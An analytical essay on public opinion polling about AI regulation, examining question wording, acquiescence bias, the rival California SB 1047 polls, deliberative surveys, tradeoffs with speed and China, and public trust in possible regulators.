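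The format may also have changed the party gap on formal review, but this is less certain. Republicans were 2 points more supportive than Democrats on the support-or-oppose question, while Democrats were 12 points more supportive on the forced choice. If different people had answered each question, the margin of error on that 14-point swing would be about 13 points. The same people answered both, which probably makes the true margin smaller, so the change is likely to be real. But the support-or-oppose question attributed the idea to White House officials, while the forced choice mentioned "some officials" and compared the review with drug approval. Democrats may have been reacting to the mention of the White House more than to the format.

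The design effect for a whole sample only approximates the design effect for each party. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 3,040 adults in June. It reported margins of error of 4.6 points for 878 Republicans and 4.1 points for 1,706 Democrats, which imply design effects of about 1.9 and 3.0. More pollsters should report a margin for each party, since newspapers often report party figures with the margin for the full sample.

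AIPI checked its panel in 2023 by paying YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word, and it reports that the results were close. This is reassuring about AIPI's fieldwork, but YouGov's respondents are also volunteers, so both panels could miss the same kinds of people.

### The habit of agreeing, and the order of questions

The three highest figures in AIPI's survey came from agree-or-disagree statements. Among respondents, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", 84% that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

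Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, may account for part of the support found in polls. Researchers can measure it by giving one random group a statement and another group its opposite. Suppose 84% of the first group agree that Congress should address a risk, but only 74% of the second reject the statement that Congress should leave it alone. The 10-point difference would show acquiescence, and the best estimate of real support would be the average of the two figures, about 79%.

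Hill and Roberts ran experiments of this kind in 2023 on conspiracy theories and misinformation. According to *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, they found that acquiescence could raise the estimated share of people who hold some of these beliefs by 50% or more, so an apparent 30% might really be 20%. The effect was largest among younger people, the least educated, and those at either end of the political spectrum.

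This does not justify cutting AIPI's 84% by a third. Conspiracy beliefs are rare, so a few careless "yes" answers make a large relative difference, whereas most people who agree with a popular statement probably mean it. More relevantly, acquiescence grows when people have no firm opinion, and few voters have one about AI control. AIPI did not publish reversed versions of its statements, so the size of the effect is unknown. The statement about Congress also asserts that there is a "serious risk" of losing control before calling for action, so respondents had to accept or reject both together.

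Forced choices avoid this problem because neither option is simply "yes", but they can still favour whichever option appears first. The Pew Research Center (2019) found in 21 of its surveys that the order of the options changed the results by 3 points on average when respondents ticked all the items that applied, and by 0 points when they had to answer yes or no to each item. Pew considered this comparison tentative. A 3-point change hardly matters when a majority is 78% to 8%, but it could alter a close ranking, such as the narrow lead of legal liability in Anthropic's list of safeguards.

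Question order matters too, because earlier questions affect what people have in mind. In AIPI's toplines, the choice between mandatory standards and no regulation is question 26. If AIPI kept to the printed order, respondents had by then read repeatedly about cyberattacks and bioweapons and had just considered whether humans might lose control of AI. Someone answering the same question at the start of a survey might have been less sure. Order effects also make trends harder to interpret. Pew Research Center advises pollsters who want to measure change to keep the wording and surrounding questions similar.

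### The rival polls on California's SB 1047

The clearest example of how much wording can matter comes from California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to prepare safety plans. According to The American Prospect, it covered only developers who spent more than $100 million training a model, and it would have let the state attorney general sue them in certain cases where a model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety.

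Supporters and opponents of the bill both commissioned polls of likely voters in California. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that co-sponsored the bill, paid for David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which polled 800 people from 18 to 22 May and found 77% in favour. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed the bill, promoted Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), which polled 1,005 people from 9 to 12 August and found 28% in favour, 46% opposed and 26% neutral.

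Sampling error could explain about 5 points of this 49-point difference. The polls also used different recruitment methods and took place three months apart, but their different descriptions of the bill are a much more likely cause.

After criticism of its earlier surveys on SB 1047, the AI Policy Institute worked with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who was sceptical of AI regulation, to write new questions for a third poll. They surveyed 1,018 likely voters on 13 and 14 September. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

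| What respondents read | Supporters' poll, May | Opponents' poll, August | Joint poll, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have to comply | Companies developing "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" | The only companies mentioned are "small startup companies" | Developers of large AI models |
| What the law would do | Require tests before release, and "reasonable safeguards" if the tests show a risk of catastrophe | Create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" | Require safety protocols, audits and certified compliance, and create a state board |
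| Penalty | The attorney general could hold companies accountable | Fines of possibly tens of millions of dollars for not implementing "orders from state bureaucrats" | Civil action by the attorney general |
| Danger from AI | Attacks on the financial system and power grid, biological weapons | None | Cyberattacks, biological weapons |
| Argument against the bill | None | Companies could leave, taking investment and jobs | Harm to open-source AI, and more power for a few companies |
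| Result | 77% support | 28% support, 46% oppose | 62% support, 25% oppose |

The opponents' version is more misleading. A startup that could spend over $100 million on training one model would hardly be small, and respondents learned nothing about what the bill was meant to prevent. In the previous question, they had also been told that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. The Chamber told The American Prospect that its wording came directly from the bill, with an emphasis on the penalties, but a question can still give a false impression of a bill while using its language.

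The supporters' version is closer to the bill but still one-sided. It names three disasters, uses the word "reasonable" twice and mentions no cost. Support rose to 82% after respondents heard about the bill's core provisions, which is unsurprising if they didn't also hear critics' views.

Sponsors usually influence polls by choosing the description, the preceding questions and which results to publish. The Chamber promoted its figures before it released the full results. On the other side, Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, announced in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) that 80% of registered voters nationwide wanted Newsom to sign it. Most of those voters lived outside California.

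The joint poll deserves the most weight, because Ball had good reason to object to a question that favoured the bill. In the AI Policy Institute's own *SB 1047 Survey* (July 2024), which also gave arguments from both sides, 59% of 1,000 Californians supported the bill, 20% opposed it and 22% were not sure. No pollster seems to have given the rival texts to random halves of one sample, which would have measured the effect of the wording directly. The two balanced polls still suggest that about 60% of Californians supported the bill after a short account of both sides.

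That support was not very firm. When AIPI asked in July whether state legislators should vote for the bill, only 47% said yes and 38% were not sure. Support for individual provisions ranged from 74% for safety measures to 53% for a new state division that would oversee compliance. Just 13% opposed the division and 34% were not sure, so its lower support came mostly from uncertainty rather than hostility to a regulator.

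In the same survey, 34% of respondents didn't know whether Newsom should sign the bill. AIPI then asked whether it was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, apparently without a "not sure" option. 60% answered "just right", 25% "not aggressive enough" and 14% "too aggressive". Apparently, many people who had no opinion on whether the bill should become law still judged its strength when they couldn't say they were unsure.

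The reported margins of error are also misleading to compare. The margins were 3.5 points for the supporters' poll and 3.09 for the opponents' poll, almost exactly the figures for simple random samples of 800 and 1,005. The margin for AIPI's July poll was 5.2 points, which implies a design effect of about 2.8. That poll looks the least precise of the three partly because its margin allows for weighting.

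### A checklist for reading a poll

- Find the full question. If the sponsor published only a summary, the figure may show little more than support for a label.
- Look at what else respondents could choose. Support for a licence over no regulation is not support for a licence over mandatory testing.
- Check whether they read arguments from both sides, and whether the question named a politician or party.
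- Look for a "not sure" option. Without one, expect higher figures for both support and opposition.
- Find out who paid, and read the questions that came just before.
- Work out the margin for the group in the headline. For *n* people it is about 98/√*n* points, plus roughly a third for a weighted online poll like AIPI's. For a gap between two groups of similar size, multiply the result by 1.4.
- Treat a change between two polls as a trend only if the wording, the answer options and the kind of sample stayed the same.

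## Whether support survives costs and counterarguments

People who support licensing AI developers in a one-sentence poll question might change their minds once a bill faced lobbying, advertising and opposition from politicians. Pollsters have tried to test this in two ways. Some conduct deliberative surveys, which give respondents a briefing and arguments from both sides before asking for their view. Others mention a drawback in the question itself, usually slower development or the loss of America's lead over China.

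### A briefing and ten arguments

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (PPC) has run the most thorough deliberative surveys on AI rules. According to PPC's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, respondents read a short briefing on an issue and a proposal, rate arguments for and against the proposal, and then recommend what their elected officials should do. Experts from each side of the debate review the text beforehand. PPC surveyed 3,610 registered voters from 16 to 23 February 2024 and 1,202 adults from 30 July to 7 August 2025, drawing both samples from online opt-in panels.

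The Program for Public Consultation's questionnaire *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) begins with the benefits of AI, including new drugs, earlier detection of tumours and several trillion dollars of economic growth. It then lists harms and explains that a government can either act after a product has hurt someone or try to prevent the harm, as it does when it requires tests for new drugs.

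The main proposal covered AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or insurance. The government, or a third party it had verified, would test each new program for legal compliance, security and bias. A program that failed "would not be approved for general use".

This is a form of pre-release approval, but a program that scores loan applications is very different from a frontier model. The briefing mentioned AI that escapes human control and some experts' view that such fears are exaggerated, but left the subject for later. Support might be higher for frontier models because the possible harm is greater, or lower because nobody has a reliable test for that harm.

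Respondents then rated ten arguments, which alternated between the two sides, starting with one in favour and ending with one against.

| Argument about testing before use | Found it convincing | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **For:** government should prevent harm, as it does with drugs and chemicals | 83% | 83% | 86% |
| **For:** companies cut corners on safety to beat competitors | 84% | 86% | 84% |
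| **For:** errors by AI have already done irreversible harm | 84% | 86% | 84% |
| **For:** companies have used AI to harm their own customers | 82% | 85% | 83% |
| **For:** many programs are biased against some groups | 77% | 77% | 79% |
| **Against:** it would slow development, raise prices and hurt innovation | 60% | 65% | 57% |
| **Against:** industry can set standards faster than government | 64% | 69% | 60% |
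| **Against:** existing laws already make companies liable | 62% | 66% | 60% |
| **Against:** companies that harm customers will lose them | 59% | 66% | 54% |
| **Against:** federal officials would build their own bias into the tests | 69% | 73% | 69% |

Every argument convinced a majority, so many people must have been convinced by both sides. At least 43% found both the first argument in favour and the first argument against convincing. They may have seen some merit in each, or some may have called anything they read convincing (acquiescence). The two sides differ more clearly in the share who chose "very convincing", which ranged from 33% to 47% for the arguments in favour and from 19% to 25% for those against.

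After considering the objections, 79% of respondents favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it. The most effective objection was that officials might be biased, but at least 48% of the sample found it convincing and still favoured the proposal. Republicans found every objection more convincing than Democrats did, but their final support was about the same (84% and 81%). Support was lower among independents, at 63%.

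Some of the support was lukewarm. Before the final question, respondents rated the proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". Seventy percent gave it 6 or more, so at least 9 percentage points of the 79% final support came from people who had rated it "just tolerable" or worse. Among independents, only 52% gave it 6 or more.

Supporters could also point to specific cases, including a program that wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud, some of whom lost their homes, and insurers whose software rejected valid claims. The five opposing arguments were all general, and none mentioned China, lost jobs or small companies. In an actual campaign against a licensing law, opponents would find their own stories, perhaps about a startup that closed while it waited for a permit.

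### PPC's results across three years

PPC asked about testing and audits again in a February 2026 national survey of 2,509 adults. The table shows total support for each proposal, followed in brackets by support among Republicans and then Democrats.

| Proposal | February 2024 | July–August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making AI must pass a government test before use | 81% (76, 88) | 79% (84, 81) | 78% (78, 82) |
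| Government may audit such programs and require fixes | 77% (74, 82) | 78% (82, 78) | 74% (73, 77) |
| Companies must explain how they trained the AI, on request | 72% (67, 81) | 74% (77, 76) | – |
| A new federal agency for AI | 74% (68, 81) | – | 80% (79, 85) |
| International regulation of large-scale AI | 77% (71, 84), by an agency | – | 77% (78, 82), by a treaty |

The 2024 question about an international agency comes closest to frontier AI. The Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that would set standards for large-scale AI and could monitor and inspect projects. The description does not mention a power to license them. Most respondents found many of the objections in that survey convincing too, including that international agencies may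 abuse their power.

PPC's 2024 and 2025 surveys gave everyone the briefing and the arguments, with no randomly assigned control group. Because of this weakness, the surveys show how much support remained at the end but not whether the arguments had raised or lowered it.

The 2026 survey allows a rough comparison of support with and without arguments. Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) explains that PPC chose the questions because the policies had won support in both parties in its earlier surveys with briefings and arguments. This implies that the 2026 respondents read only a short description. If so, support for testing was almost the same with the arguments (79%) as without them (78%). Support for a federal agency was 6 points higher without them, which is more than the 3.4 points or so that chance would explain. The arguments against a new agency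 may have persuaded some people in 2024, or opinion may have changed by 2026. Either way, hearing both sides doesn't seem to have lowered support for any of these proposals by more than a few points.

The Program for Public Consultation (PPC) put the same questions to 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts between 27 May and 25 June 2026. Its *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that support for a federal agency ranged from 75% to 83% across these places, and support for a government-designed test from 71% to 85%. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* is almost certainly describing this survey when it reports that voters in political battlegrounds wanted a new agency and a test "to ensure that AI models are safe". That description is too broad, since PPC asked about programs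 that make decisions on matters like insurance claims and hiring, and the test would check for legal compliance, privacy, security and bias. A reader of the Examiner article could easily think the survey asked about frontier models.

### Slower development

Pollsters who mention a drawback of regulation most often mention delay. In a 2025 survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with America's technological position, Gallup asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if this meant reducing those rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

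The question is fair in that each option has a drawback. But Gallup didn't specify the rules, and "maintain" suggests they already exist. A respondent who wanted to keep current privacy law and add nothing for frontier developers would have chosen the same answer as one who wanted licensing. Data security is also popular for reasons that have little to do with dangerous AI models.

Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Its *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. The poll also offered four views on what American AI companies should do. Of those interviewed, 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47%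 wanted them to slow down. El Balad's *استطلاع*, an Arabic news report on the poll, adds that 14% wanted them to keep the current pace and 5% wanted them to speed up.

Both questions were asked at a time of unusual alarm, soon after several security breaches by AI agents. Quinnipiac published the poll the day after the voluntary safety accord between President Trump and technology companies, so the two have become conflated. But the interviews ended two days before the accord, so the 86% figure does not measure support for it.

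A larger problem with treating the 86% as support that survives a drawback is that 77% of the same sample wanted companies to slow down or stop, so most respondents already wanted the slower development they were warned about. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of adults also thought that AI was developing too fast, and 8% too slowly. Warning people that safety rules would slow development may therefore give them a reason to support the rules, even though the warning is meant as an objection.

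The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports a 2025 Axios Harris poll in which 77% thought companies should take the time to get AI right, even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred to move fast. This is close to Gallup's 80%, though Axios Harris asked only what companies should do, not what the law should require. Some of Gallup's respondents may therefore simply dislike haste.

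The lowest figure comes from the September 2025 survey for Demand Progress, in which 54% chose more government oversight even if it meant slower progress. Those respondents had to want more government oversight, while Gallup's only had to want to keep some rules. That probably explains much of the 26-point difference, and a licensing law is closer to what Demand Progress asked about. None of these pollsters told respondents how long the delay would be or what they would have to wait for. A patient hoping for a new cancer drug might accept a month's delay but refuse five years.

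### Losing the lead to China

The risk of falling behind China is a better test of support, because many Americans want the United States to lead in AI. In Gallup's survey, 79% thought it important for the country to have more advanced AI than others. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% gave it a 10. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% considered it important to stay ahead of China, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). That article, by Bloomberg, notes that the poll doesn't make clear how people would rank staying ahead of China against safety.

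AP-NORC asked how important several goals should be for the government. About 8 in 10 adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Respondents could give every goal the top rating, so the gap suggests, but does not show, that the public would put safety first if the two goals conflicted. Four other pollsters made the conflict more explicit.

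| Pollster | Option for caution or rules | Option for speed or leadership | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development, to manage potential risks to the US | Rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 8 in 10 to 2 in 10 |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the lead might go to China | Keeping the lead rather than adopting stricter rules | A majority for stricter rules |
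| Public First, undated | Responsible development, even if countries like China took the lead | Staying at the technological frontier | 35% to 43% |
| America's New Majority Project, undated | Policies that limit rapid AI development | Policies for developing AI as quickly as possible | 66% to 19%, then 50% to 33% after questions about China |

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports the Fox News result. From 12 to 15 December, two polling firms, one Democratic and one Republican, surveyed 1,001 registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file. The sample is better than those of most polls on AI, but the wording of the question favors the cautious option. It mentions China only as a reason to hurry, and the cautious option doesn't warn that America might lose its lead, so respondents could choose it and assume that the United States would stay ahead anyway.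 The question also doesn't mention regulation, so the majority who chose caution could include people who trust companies to be careful on their own.

The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if this might give China the lead, but it gives no percentages for this question, so the size of the majority is unclear. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, though by a smaller margin than in other groups. A year earlier, the firm had asked 2,299 voters about a milder drawback, that stricter rules would make American companies less competitive, and found majorities for the rules in every party group. TIME also reported an AI Policy Institute survey in which most voters were sceptical of racing China without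 domestic rules.

Public First, a polling and research company, found the opposite. When it made Americans choose, 43% preferred to stay at the technological frontier and 35% preferred responsible development even if other countries such as China took the lead. The small difference in wording probably matters, because Change Research presented losing the lead as a possibility while Public First asked respondents to accept it. "Responsible development" is also a vaguer benefit than stricter rules, and Public First's report seems to date from the early years of ChatGPT, when fewer people were worried about AI. Still, the result suggests that the majority for safety can disappear when people are asked to accept a definite loss they care about.

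A poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, best shows how far an argument can move people. The group first asked whether respondents preferred policies that limit rapid AI development or policies that allow it, and 66% chose limits while 19% chose speed. After respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, the group asked again. Support for limits fell to 50% and support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33%, which cut the lead for limits from 47 points to 17.

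The group presents this as evidence that the Chinese threat can soften support for restrictions, and the change is too large to ignore. But no comparison group answered twice without hearing about China. Some people change their answers whenever a pollster repeats a question, and others may have guessed what the pollster wanted. Respondents also didn't hear the opposing case, for instance that safety rules might protect American models from Chinese theft. The group's summary gives no date or sample size, though the most recent item it mentions is a White House document from 2022.

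Limits on AI still led after a one-sided argument. 43% of respondents agreed that Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home, but only 33% favoured moving as fast as possible. So at least 10% saw Chinese leadership as the greater risk and still did not choose speed. A fall of 16 points would be serious for a licensing bill but not necessarily fatal. Support for licensing in Britain would drop from 71% to 55%, still a majority, while support in the Demand Progress survey would drop from 54% to 38%.

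### Party cues

Voters often take their view of an unfamiliar bill from politicians they trust. PPC's surveys presented arguments without party labels, so respondents who knew little about AI policy had to judge them on content. Many Republicans in the 2025 sample may not have known that Trump's AI Action Plan, published that July, recommended against regulation. The 84% support for government tests among Republicans in that sample could fall if Trump attacked a particular bill, and Democratic support could fall if he endorsed it.

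*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used survey data on attitudes to AI and EU regulation to map which opinions go together. People's support for legal requirements depended largely on whether they thought current regulation was adequate, and the paper concludes that citizens do more than follow partisan cues. But the study is correlational and did not expose anyone to a cue, so people's belief that current rules are inadequate may itself have come from a party or a newspaper.

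Only a randomised experiment that adds or removes a politician's name can isolate the effect of that name on support. In one such experiment, part of Verasight's June 2026 survey, support for transferring half of AI companies' stock to a public fund was 5 points lower when the question named Bernie Sanders. With about 845 people in each half of the sample, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.5 points before accounting for weighting, so the drop could well be due to chance. The experiment also concerned public ownership, and people may infer less from Sanders's name on that issue than they would from a Republican president's name on safety rules.

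*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the largest randomised study of AI rules, a conjoint experiment on policy features in seven countries. Respondents on average preferred regulation that put safety ahead of innovation. This is evidence about what people value, but it does not show how they would respond if their own party opposed a bill. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this for a licence or another safety rule on frontier developers.

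### Higher prices, lost jobs and small firms

Tests, audits and the staff of a licensing body cost money, and one of PPC's objections warned that AI businesses would pass their costs on to consumers. The same paragraph also argued that AI programs are nothing like drugs, that government would slow development, and that caution would hurt innovation. Sixty percent found the paragraph convincing, but the result doesn't show how many of them were thinking of prices.

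In PPC's 2025 survey, 72% of people with household incomes under $30,000 supported testing, compared with 87% of those with incomes over $150,000. Concern about higher prices probably doesn't explain this difference, because the same gap appeared in support for labels on deepfakes (70% and 85%), where none of the objections mentioned prices.

Public First found that a tax on the use of AI models was one of only three AI policies it tested that more people considered a bad idea than a good one. The tax would have cost users money directly, while companies pay for most safety rules. People might react to a licence as they did to the tax if they expected it to make AI subscriptions more expensive. A pollster could test this by including a specific price increase in the question.

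Polls have presented jobs mainly as a reason to regulate AI. In AP-NORC's October poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it highly important for the government to protect the country's workers from the effects of AI. The California Chamber of Commerce's poll on SB 1047 included the opposite argument, that regulation destroys jobs, but the effect of that warning cannot be isolated because the poll's description of the bill was slanted.

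The objection that a licence would protect large companies from competition has been tested least, although it applies to licensing more than to any other rule. Much of the cost of a licence is fixed. OpenAI or Google can easily pay for a compliance department and wait six months for a decision, while a new company may run out of money first. Established firms also get to know the regulator and may help to write its standards. Supporters reply that a law could cover only the few developers who spend enormous sums on training, so a company too small to afford a licence would not need one. This answer is weaker for the competitors that matter most, well-funded newcomers that want to challenge the leaders.

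PPC left this objection out of its arguments on testing. The joint poll on SB 1047 included a version of it, and a majority still supported the bill. But respondents read it alongside another objection and arguments in favour, and SB 1047 did not require a licence. Verasight found suspicion about companies' motives for proposing rules, so the objection could persuade people who dislike the companies and would normally support strict rules. They might equally want a stricter licence instead.

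An experiment could settle much of this. One random group would read a short description of a licence. A second would read the same text with the argument that it would shut out competitors, and a third would also read the reply about exempting smaller companies. The groups would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual confidence level, each group needs

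*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ) / ( *p*₁ − *p*₂ )²

Detecting a fall in support from 70% to 65% would take about 1,370 people per group in a simple random sample, and about 2,500 per group in an online panel weighted like the AI Policy Institute's. A panel survey with three groups would need about 7,600 people, more than seven times as many as the institute interviewed in June 2026. Detecting a fall of 16 points, like the one in the China question, would take fewer than 300 people per group.

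## Whom people would trust to run the regime

Arguments about cost and competition apply no matter who issues a licence, but voters may also object to the issuer. Most American proposals would have part of the federal government issue licences, and most Americans doubt that the federal government can regulate AI well.

Many people who want AI rules also distrust the government. The University of Southern California surveyed 2,980 adults from a nationally representative panel in October 2026. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reports that 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. On data centres, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's best interest, and 59% distrusted the national government. So at least 35% of the sample wanted the government to do more about AI and also distrusted it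 on data centres.

These views can be consistent, because someone who thinks the government has failed to regulate AI has a good reason to lack confidence in it. The Los Angeles Times article on AP-NORC's October poll quotes a Utah science teacher who complained that the government would let AI companies "do whatever they want". In that poll, 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. If many of them share the teacher's reasons, their low opinion of the government comes partly from wanting AI regulated.

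### Confidence in the federal government

Fox News (2026) surveyed 1,005 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file, from 23 to 26 January. Sixty-three percent lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to "properly regulate AI technology" (poll wording quoted in Bevan, 2026, *To AI or Not To AI?*), while 36% had some or a great deal of confidence. In a CBS News poll, two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure appropriate uses of AI. People could expect this failure because they think officials are incapable or because they think officials don't want to try.

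Fox describes the lack of confidence as largely unchanged since 2023, but different people now lack it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 adults from the Pew Research Center's randomly recruited panel, conducted from 17 to 23 February. The party figures come from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

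| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Between the two surveys, Trump replaced Joe Biden as president. Doubts about the government rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans. In a Fox News (2025) poll from the first summer of Trump's term, 52% of Republicans were confident that the government could regulate AI properly, compared with 30% of Democrats and 25% of independents. These questions seem to measure confidence in the current administration as well as in government generally. A licensing law would outlast the administration that signed it, and Democrats might well become the more confident party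 again under a Democratic president.

### The RAND study of who should manage powerful AI

The most detailed American study of which institutions people would trust is *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), published in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). It surveyed 2,000 adults through RAND's American Life Panel in March and April 2025, and weighted the answers to match the population's age, sex, race, education and income. This is the survey in which 72% rated American leadership in AI at 6 or higher out of 10.

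Respondents first rated how important it was for a responsible entity, "such as the U.S. government or a non-profit organization", to monitor and oversee the most capable systems. Seventy-eight percent gave a rating of 6 or higher, and 48% gave the maximum of 10. They then answered the question "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" They could choose "none of the above" or one of six answers shown in random order: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, or no oversight.

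"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who chose one of the six options, more than half picked the multinational or the public-private partnership. The US government and private firms had moderate support.

Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as a way of giving no opinion. That is plausible, since the question had no "not sure" option, but the answer could equally mean that the respondent trusted none of these bodies. The difference matters for a licensing bill because people who distrust all of the listed bodies may be less willing than people without an opinion to accept whichever regulator Congress creates.

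The question was also about who should "manage and operate" AI systems, which is a different job from licensing them. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, approves medicines but does not make them. Someone who wanted private firms to run AI models under a federal licence would have had no obvious answer. The study's results are therefore weak evidence against a federal licensing body, and may mostly show that people don't want the government to run powerful AI itself.

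A regression in the study shows which views went with which choices. For each arrangement, it estimated

ln( P(arrangement) / P(none of the above) ) = *a* + *b* × rating + other factors

where the rating is the importance that a respondent gave to monitoring. The coefficient *b* was 0.208 for a multinational partnership, 0.111 for the US government and −0.097 for private firms. Take two otherwise similar people, one of whom rates monitoring at 10 and the other at 5. The first person's odds of choosing an arrangement over "none of the above" are *e*^(5*b*) times the second person's, or about 2.8 times as high for a multinational partnership, 1.7 times for the US government and 0.6 times for private firms. So people who cared more about oversight leaned away from companies and towards governments, especially governments acting together.

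People who scored five points higher on concern about Chinese leadership in AI had roughly twice the odds of choosing the US government and about 70% higher odds of choosing private firms, but their odds of choosing multinational partnerships did not clearly differ. Men and people with higher incomes were more likely to choose either kind of partnership. The regression did not include party affiliation, so the study can't show whether Democrats and Republicans would trust different institutions.

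### Choosing between government and industry

Pollsters get very different answers about who should regulate AI depending on how many bodies respondents may choose. In the December 2025 Fox News poll that Balara reported, voters had to pick one. The technology industry got 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%, while about one in ten thought nobody should regulate AI. Industry came first only because the three public options, which together got 61%, split the vote.

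Fox News (2026) also polled 1,002 voters from 15 to 18 May, asking how much responsibility each body should have. This time respondents could give a great deal of responsibility to more than one, and 54% gave it to the technology industry, 51% to the federal government and 39% to state governments. The 3-point gap between industry and the federal government could easily be due to chance. Voters who give the industry a great deal of responsibility may still want the government to regulate it, just as someone can hold a carmaker responsible for safe brakes and want the government to inspect them. In the same poll, 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 80% wanted regulation to put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

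More Americans want the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI than want state governments to. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 U.S. adults in February and March, in which 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% were not sure. Democrats chose the federal government more often than Republicans did (57% to 47%), although Democrats had far less confidence in it.

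Most Americans also want the government to lead on AI-related threats to national security, which a frontier licence would address. Gallup (2025) found that 96% wanted the government to handle these threats, including 62% who wanted it to take the lead instead of businesses.

The Harris Poll and HarrisX surveyed voters for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), published on 2 October, reports that 74% wanted AI "regulated by a bipartisan government agency". The word "bipartisan" probably raised support by easing the worry that one party would control the regulator. If the alternative was no regulation, we can infer little from the 74% about whether people prefer an agency to independent experts.

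### Trust in other democracies

Distrust of the national regulator is less of a problem in most other democracies. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 25 countries in early 2025, with 28,333 respondents outside the United States and 3,605 Americans for the questions about trust. It asked how much people trusted the European Union, China, the United States and their own country to regulate AI effectively. Nearly all of the 25 countries are electoral democracies, although observers dispute this for a few, such as Turkey. The medians below cover all 25.

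| Regulator | Median trust | Median distrust | Spread among democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% | From 89% in India and 72% in Israel to 44% in the US and 22% in Greece |
| European Union | 53% | 34% | About 70% in Germany and the Netherlands, about 40% in Italy and Greece, a third or less in Brazil and Argentina |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 60% or more in India, Israel and Kenya, but broad distrust in most of Europe |
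| China | 27% | 60% | Higher than trust in the US in Indonesia and South Africa |

About two-thirds or more of people in Germany, the Netherlands and Australia trusted their own country to regulate AI. Americans were almost evenly divided, with 44% trusting their country and 47% not. About as many Americans trusted the European Union (43%), and fewer distrusted it (40%).

Some of this spread may come from the survey method. Interviewers visited people at home in India and phoned them in most of Europe, while Americans mostly answered online, where there is less pressure to be polite about one's country. The wording also seems to matter. In its international survey, Pew asked about trust in the country, and 47% of Americans gave a distrustful answer. When Pew asked about confidence in the US government 11 months later, 67% had little or none. Opinion probably did not change that much in 11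 months.

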